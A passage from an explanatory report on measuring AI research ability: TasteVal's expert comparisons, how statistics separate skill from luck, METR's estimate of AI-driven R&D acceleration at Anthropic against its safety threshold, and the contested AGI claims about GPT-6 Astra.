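| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

The expert therefore needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5, which is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above 1. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its result hardly changes when everyone is scored on the other seven.

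The comparison is stricter than "as good as an expert" suggests, because it measures a model's average over six attempts per task against the best of about three people. If results are normally distributed, the best of three people will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

The interval is also too narrow, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' attempts but kept the experts' results fixed. The interval therefore leaves out chance variation in which two or three experts attempted a task and how well their ideas happened to work. If that variation added as much uncertainty as everything else combined, the interval would run from about 0.9 to nearly 6, and Opus 5.5's lead over the experts could be due to chance.

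Experts and models also worked differently. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also combined several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The best experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5. A model can evidently score well and still lack habits that people rely on when money is short and results are noisy.

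More deliberation may help. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Claude Opus 5 idle during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thinking and notes. The model began to write down predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

### Two rates of progress from one test

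Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. The final score, measured on the same attempts at the same tasks, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

They can differ so much because research has diminishing returns. A simple reading of Opus 5.5's two results implies that 2.3 times as much computing raises a score by 14%. If this relationship holds at every level, doubling the computing would raise the score by about 11%, and doubling the score would take about 80 times as much computing. A small lead in the final score can therefore correspond to a large saving in time.

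In most attempts, an expert's score probably rises quickly at first and slowly later. Weak models finish with scores that an expert passes early on. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a compute multiplier of 0.07, so the expert would match its final score in under three hours. Strong models finish with scores at which the expert's progress is slow, so a slightly higher score corresponds to many more hours of expert work. Some of the acceleration in the compute multiplier may therefore come from this slowdown rather than from models improving faster at choosing experiments.

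Each measure suits a different purpose. A laboratory short of chips cares about computing saved, while a client who wants the best result by a deadline cares about the final score. Anyone setting a threshold of "twice as good as the best expert" has to specify which measure they mean. Opus 5.5's estimated compute multiplier is already above 2. If the final score keeps doubling every 14.6 months, it will reach 2 in about another year.

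### What quick feedback leaves out

Scoring a result in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes, and the practice score is a good guide to the final one. The owner who took out the bank loan had no such quick and reliable feedback.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method and the practice data on four tasks. The Researcher knew that its work would be scored, but had to work out what good work would look like. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version. They would presumably have done worse too, so 0.54 understates how the model compares with people under the same conditions.

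TasteVal also provides the problem, so a Researcher never has to decide that a question is uninteresting and choose another. Progress on these tasks also did not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by AI systems, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted an existing recipe, and 8% changed part of a known method. The test therefore cannot show whether models match people at having new ideas, because people did not need new ideas to set the baseline.

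OpenAI describes a similar limit in its own research work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where GPT-6 Astra did about as well as the best experts. Both findings can be true if the hard part at OpenAI is deciding what to measure, because in TasteVal that is decided before the model begins.

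### Judging what is worth doing

METR went further in its November 2026 update and tested judgment on tasks that had no automatic score. In one task from Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

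However, METR also rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these test-design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true, because a design can be competent even if METR would not want to run it. Good researchers also have many ideas that their colleagues turn down. If METR would find only one in ten human designs useful, there would be about a 35% chance that it would find none of ten equally good AI designs useful. To judge whether the models are below human level, METR's staff would have to rate human and AI designs without knowing which were which.

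The philosophy task does include a human comparison, and it isolates judgment well because no experiment can reveal the right score. But this also means the evaluator has to use some group's opinion as the standard, and a model that disagrees with that group could be wrong or could have noticed something the group missed. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

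TasteVal and METR's tasks together suggest that the best models of late 2026 are roughly as good as experts at searching for a better result when someone else supplies the goal and a quick, reliable score. The evidence that the models can choose the goal themselves is much weaker, partly because they did badly at it and partly because few people have done the same tasks.

### Separating skill from luck

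A good plan can fail, or a bad one succeed, because of events outside the planner's control, such as the bankruptcy of a supplier or a rival. Suppose that one planner is better than another by half a standard deviation, measured on the results a single planner would get from repeated attempts. The worse planner will still win a single contest 36% of the time.

To detect a difference of d standard deviations between the averages of two groups, an evaluator needs about

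n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

runs on each side. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With d = 0.5, the answer is 63.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance that the worse planner wins a single contest | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 252 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 63 |
| 1 | 24% | 16 |
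| 1.8 | 10% | 5 |

Vending-Bench 2's five runs per model can therefore reveal only very large differences. The evaluator may need even more runs than the formula gives, because it assumes that results follow a normal distribution, and a few huge successes often skew business profits.

Running a model 63 times in a simulation is affordable. It would cost about $18,000 at TasteVal's prices, but 63 attempts by experts would cost about $575,000. If 63 real AI-run shops each lost as much as the one in San Francisco reportedly did, they would lose $3.9 million in total, not counting the cost of the 63 human-run shops needed for comparison.

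If a system equals people, a test with an equivalence margin of half a standard deviation needs about 69 runs from each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

In a simulation, the evaluator can reduce the number of runs needed by giving the person and the model the same customers, late deliveries and price rises, then comparing their results one scenario at a time. If results in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.6, about 25 pairs give the same precision as 63 unpaired runs on each side. This works less well when the simulation includes rivals, because they react to each player's choices and the games soon diverge.

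Another way is to judge decisions instead of outcomes. An evaluator could take 200 decision points from the records of real businesses, give people and the model only what the owner knew at the time, and have experienced managers rate the choices without knowing who made them. A year of one business's records could supply dozens of separate results, and a sound decision would get credit even if bad luck later ruined it. But the managers may share mistaken beliefs about what works, and the test wouldn't show how the model handles the consequences of its own earlier choices. The evaluator would still need a smaller number of complete runs to check that the decisions the managers rated highly actually made money.

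## Checking a safety threshold for automated AI research

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The main developers have therefore put thresholds for automated research into their safety policies, and in 2026 Anthropic had to check its own threshold repeatedly. TasteVal covers only the choice of experiments, but a company checking its threshold has to judge how AI affects all of a researcher's work, from writing code to deciding what to study next.

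### What the companies wrote down

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to levels of capability. ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an earlier wording, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which developers use it. In 2025 Anthropic split these into two levels, with replacing a researcher as the lower one. Under version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, AI would instead have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" to cross the threshold.

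OpenAI and Google DeepMind also distinguish what AI can do from how fast research progresses. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earlier policy: do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| OpenAI | "High" level: help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. "Critical" level: a superhuman research agent | "Critical" level: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
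| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

A company developing AI three times as fast as before would exceed Anthropic's limit but remain well short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. Under DeepMind's wording, its evaluators would have to decide whether a threefold speedup is substantial.

### From a researcher to a rate of progress

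"Two years in one" was ambiguous because it could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic said in April 2026 that readers had pointed this out, and version 3.1 of the policy specifies that the phrase refers to capabilities. Anthropic described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

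The two readings are far apart, because researchers also need computers to try out their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

L is research labour from people or AI systems, and C is the computing power available for research and development (R&D). If AI doubles L and C stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace without more computing power, AI would have to multiply L by about 3.5. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula leaves out the size of training runs, which also affects capabilities.

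METR had also criticized the emphasis on replacement. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from automated research was low. METR (2026) objected in its May review that this argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could fully automate it. A company that watched only for AI that could replace a researcher could miss such an acceleration.

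### Evidence that AI could replace a researcher

By late 2025, benchmarks were no longer useful for ruling out that AI could replace human researchers. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher quoted by wunan, said that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum. A saturated test cannot show that a model falls short, and it still leaves out the parts of research that are hard to score.

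In 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview on a less tidy task, an unpublished machine-learning problem, to see how many of the researchers' five key insights it would find on its own. Mythos Preview found four and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two, according to hugobowne's summary in *METR*. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test these ideas. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions. A supervisor would have had to catch those faults, so four out of five is better evidence of a useful assistant than of a replacement. The test also covered only one problem.

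Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system, Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, so the scores don't simply follow general ability. Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's broad capability index, and thezvi suspects that Anthropic specialized it for internal work. Judging whether any of these scores is above or below the human level requires knowing how the researchers themselves would score.

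In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. This conclusion is consistent with the METR test, but it did not settle the question of speed.

### Asking the staff

When a company has no useful tests left, it can ask its researchers how much AI helps them. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months before.

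If AI had multiplied research labour by 12, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress almost four times as fast, even with no extra computing power. No published measurement of Anthropic's progress comes near that. The newest model may not have had time to affect the figures, but there are simpler explanations for the gap. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken her an hour. If she would never have made the chart without AI, she has gained much less than 55 minutes. She may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or she may still be waiting as long for experiments to finish as she did last year.

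Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October figures very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had already criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

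In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated AI's benefits. Such answers may still show a trend if people exaggerate by about the same amount each year.

Estimates by outsiders tend to be lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic that spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a literal fourfold gain to mean that AI helps the company as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author considers a gain that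 large very unlikely.

### Counting code, projects and tasks

Records of finished work don't depend on memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old.

In one standard economic model, if coding used to take up a share a of a researcher's time, and people keep dividing their time in the same way, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by 8ᵃ. That factor is 2 if coding took a third of the time, and 2.8 if it took half. The result depends heavily on the quality of the code. If half of it is padding, or code that nobody would previously have bothered to write, the useful increase is only fourfold and the factors fall to 1.6 and 2. Some of Kwa's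 colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to the original question, because it estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". Anthropic announced in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans may still supervise the research Claude "leads", and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

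The share of projects Claude leads can rise without any person becoming replaceable. If researchers lead 100 projects and Claude takes on 35 more that nobody had time for, Claude leads 26% of the projects, although the people do the same work as before. The index would be better evidence of replacement if Anthropic also published how many projects people lead, how important Claude's projects are, and how often a supervisor had to rescue one. Extrapolating is also risky because companies hand over the easiest work first.

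OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Human interns also need help, so to verify the comparison that the name suggests, OpenAI would have to give interns the same tasks and count how often their supervisors step in.

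### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results published with the model on 22 September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR published its own evaluation of Opus 5.5 the same day, one of many listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But tests of a single released model cannot show how fast its developer is making progress.

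METR was already investigating this at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined unreleased models' scores, computing use, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

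The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends on which models the analyst includes. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that without these models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

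When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, those low scores would account for part of the apparent acceleration. The industry-wide figure could also be lower because Anthropic really did speed up more than other developers.

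METR's overall estimate, based partly on the interviews and internal data, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of easily checked work.

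### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration that AI causes, but AI capabilities can improve faster for other reasons, so a doubling alone does not show whether the company has crossed it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised the possibility that Mythos had received an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

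METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It believes that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Experiments need computing power beyond what the final training run uses, and a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. If research labour and computing for experiments both doubled relative to their earlier trends, the pace would double under Greenblatt's formula, but the extra labour alone would raise it by only 46%. By that accounting, AI caused less than half of the increase, and Tadepalli concludes the same about Anthropic.

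Whether to subtract the computing depends on what would have happened without AI. AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, but not if it would have bought them anyway, for instance because its revenue had grown. Even perfect data from METR would not settle this question, because a policy has to specify which comparison to use.

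An experiment could measure part of the effect directly. Anthropic could randomly assign some research teams to work without AI for a month, then have the results judged by people who don't know which teams those were. But a month is short for research, and teams without AI would still benefit from tools that AI had helped to build. The experiment would also slow down some of the company's most valuable staff during a race with its competitors.

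### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

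Anthropic's denial in September and Cotra's reading in November are both compatible with the published numbers. The interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so we can't conclude with 95% confidence either that the pace had doubled or that it had not. A safety policy should put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, because a false alarm causes some delay, while a missed crossing leaves the company without the safeguards it promised.

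Attribution makes Cotra's case harder. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would need to be a factor of 2.25, which is within METR's range but above its central estimate. Under Tadepalli's accounting, the total would need to be more than 3.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Version 3 of the policy refers to progress in 2018–2024, while METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. If reasoning models had already sped up progress during METR's baseline period, the acceleration relative to 2018–2024 would be greater than 1.9. However, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its ratio too high.

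The policy also needs to state how many months count as "sustained". The 1.9 figure is an average since October 2025, so a company that accelerated gradually might have passed a factor of two only in the last few months of the year.

### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. According to thezvi, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages.

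Readers can therefore examine the argument from benchmark scores but must largely trust METR for the rest, including the 80% figure. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani mention disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access might reach a different figure.

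METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but it left out the company's uncertainty about whether it had exceeded 2, which its policy depends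 on.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

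His second reason is serious because publishing a recipe for acceleration would increase the risk that the policy is meant to limit. Anthropic could still show the full report to a few more outside evaluators under the same terms and let them publish their own estimates. In November 2026, the company had a reason to want a high figure, since it was about to sell shares to the public and fast progress appeals to investors, but it also had a reason to want a low one, since crossing the threshold would bring new obligations.

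### Whether a rate of progress can stand in for a person

None of this shows that Claude can do a researcher's job. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and assistance can be enough to meet the threshold. If AI did three-quarters of every researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, each researcher would get four times as much done. Progress would then more than double by Greenblatt's formula, but the company would still need every researcher to do the remaining quarter.

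Conversely, AI could cross the threshold for replacing entry-level researchers without speeding up progress. Suppose a company has 100 equally productive researchers, and AI becomes able to do everything that the 20 most junior ones do. If the company replaced those 20 one for one, progress would not speed up. If it kept all 100 and added 20 AI researchers, progress would be about 11% faster. In practice, a company would run thousands of copies of such a system if its computers allowed, which is why replacing a junior researcher made sense as an early warning.

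Anthropic's newer threshold is therefore based on the speed of progress rather than human-equivalence. This is reasonable for a safety policy, because the speed of progress determines how long everyone has to prepare, whether humans or AI do the work. But changes in speed take a long time to detect. METR needed about a year's worth of models to estimate a change in the trend, and the interval was still wide, whereas a company can test whether a model does a researcher's job before its staff start relying on it.

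Such a test would resemble the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but with more questions and a human baseline. Anthropic could set dozens of open questions, have both its researchers and Claude investigate them, and ask reviewers to judge the papers without knowing who wrote them. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at the company, and the blind comparison should test those contributions.

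## Why evaluators reach different verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, people who had read the same test results disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. They had different views on what a system has to do to count as AGI and who has to prove it, though hardly anyone denied that the model was very good.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He gave no pass mark, and Spyglass quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing.

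Earlier in the year, Brockman had explained his idea of AGI more fully and put progress towards it at "70 to 80%". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he expected AGI's abilities to be jagged, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra can operate software directly, and Brockman singled out its speed with spreadsheets, forms and web pages, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

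OpenAI's own figures make such a high minimum hard to accept. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multi-step business workflows across several applications. This suggests Astra cannot yet do a lot of computer work, though nobody can say how far it is from an office worker's performance without a human score on the same workflows.

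Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition and no further evidence, as Expansión notes, so evaluators have almost nothing to check. In March he had declared AGI on a podcast on the basis that an AI agent could create a company worth a billion dollars, even briefly, though he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar test. Shortly before that post, Huang had also called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

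The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus prefers to judge by a list of ten achievements he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

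Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also said that ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar video games on which Astra had scored 99.9%, measures only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

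ARC Prize, which ran that test, did not draw the same conclusion as Brockman. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It agreed that Astra had passed human parity in the number of moves it needed. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems, and the foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games on its standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so it uses the benchmark only to rule AGI out.

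### The claim that AGI already existed in February

In February 2026, seven months before Astra came out, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that existing models were already AGI. They used a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that no test draws a "bright line" around general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But they argued that people recognise clear cases without an exact threshold. We credit other people with general intelligence because of their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than we have for language models.

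Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues used. The lowest tier requires adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of the time met the first two tiers, and that almost no person would meet the third.

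They answered objections by again comparing models with people. Models state falsehoods confidently, but they pointed out that people have false memories. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but they argued that slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill worse, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. To the objection that models act only when asked, they replied that the Oracle of Delphi did the same.

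The best part of Chen and colleagues' argument is that it doesn't demand more of a machine than of a person. But olympiad medals, like the accounting exams that GPT-4 passed, are good evidence of wider ability only in a person. Their argument would need separate evidence that a model can do the ordinary things a medallist can do.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen and colleagues weakened the original meaning of AGI, which was robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that a system can do well on many benchmarks without such competence. It also objects to economic definitions of AGI as a later change in the term's meaning. The history doesn't support this objection, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military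 work.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' more interesting argument is that people and models can give the same answers but judge differently. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often classified them the same way. When the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models remained confident. The researchers take this as a reason to look beyond behaviour, but confidence is also behaviour, and a tester can score it. The experiment is therefore a good argument for penalising confident errors, but a weaker one for abandoning behavioural tests.

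Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison with people is unfair. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. But the engineers who built language models know that they work by predicting the next token, and he thinks this explains the models' behaviour without intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

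Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any program could meet his standard, since a program's mechanism always accounts for its output. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does not tell an evaluator why one model can reconcile a ledger and another cannot. Bergen himself says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

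In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection. A large enough look-up table could give the right reply to any typed message, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge a person by her answers, we rely on knowing that she produced them with a human brain and without a phone. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, which is sensible until you learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations. His objection also matters in practice, because contamination turns part of a model into something like a look-up table. But a table that held the right answer for every company would be enough for an employer who wants the accounts closed.

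The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a bigger problem in the question that Chen and colleagues asked, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because a philosopher may be right that language models have general intelligence, while a contract's AGI clause may require something else.

### Different standards

The definitions behind these verdicts differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares DeepMind's percentile levels, the ten-ability profile from Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's efficiency of learning. It concludes that these are three separate quantities, so testing will not make them converge.

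The consultancy Forrester's verdict on AGI shows how much the answer can depend on the definition. In August 2025, Forrester described AGI as software that teaches itself, collaborates and builds tools. A year later, it judged that Astra barely met two of these three criteria and announced that AGI had arrived. Forrester's lowest stage of AGI requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. The announcement may be correct by that definition, but few people would call such a system general. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria before it had a result.

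Evaluators who want to compare a system with people also have to say which people. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked this about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Marcus's list has the same problem. Roytburg presents it as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but it includes both writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do, and laughing at the right moments in a film, which nearly all of them can. Forrester complains that several of the ten items look more like tests of superintelligence. A score of one or two out of ten would be easier to interpret if Marcus separated the tasks most adults can do from those only the best can.

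Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old also depends on whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) supports his side, arguing that rising benchmark scores do not show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not test all of them. Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but whose intelligence nobody doubted. If a single serious gap disqualified a system, the same rule would disqualify many people. In practice, evaluators testing a claim that a system can replace someone need to look for gaps only in the skills the job requires, so they would test a replacement for an accountant on noticing a missing invoice but not on laughing at a film.

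### Reliability and access

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours. He used an older model, so this isn't direct evidence about Astra. Still, evaluators could score the same attempt as a success or a failure, depending on whether they only count completed tasks or also require the model to work unsupervised.

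Small error rates matter more as the work gets longer. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra's rate of hallucination, or made-up information, was 4.2%. If each answer had that chance of containing an invented fact, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 answers would be 88%. A person asking single questions might find the model more dependable than most colleagues, while an accountant using it for a whole month-end close would have to check everything.

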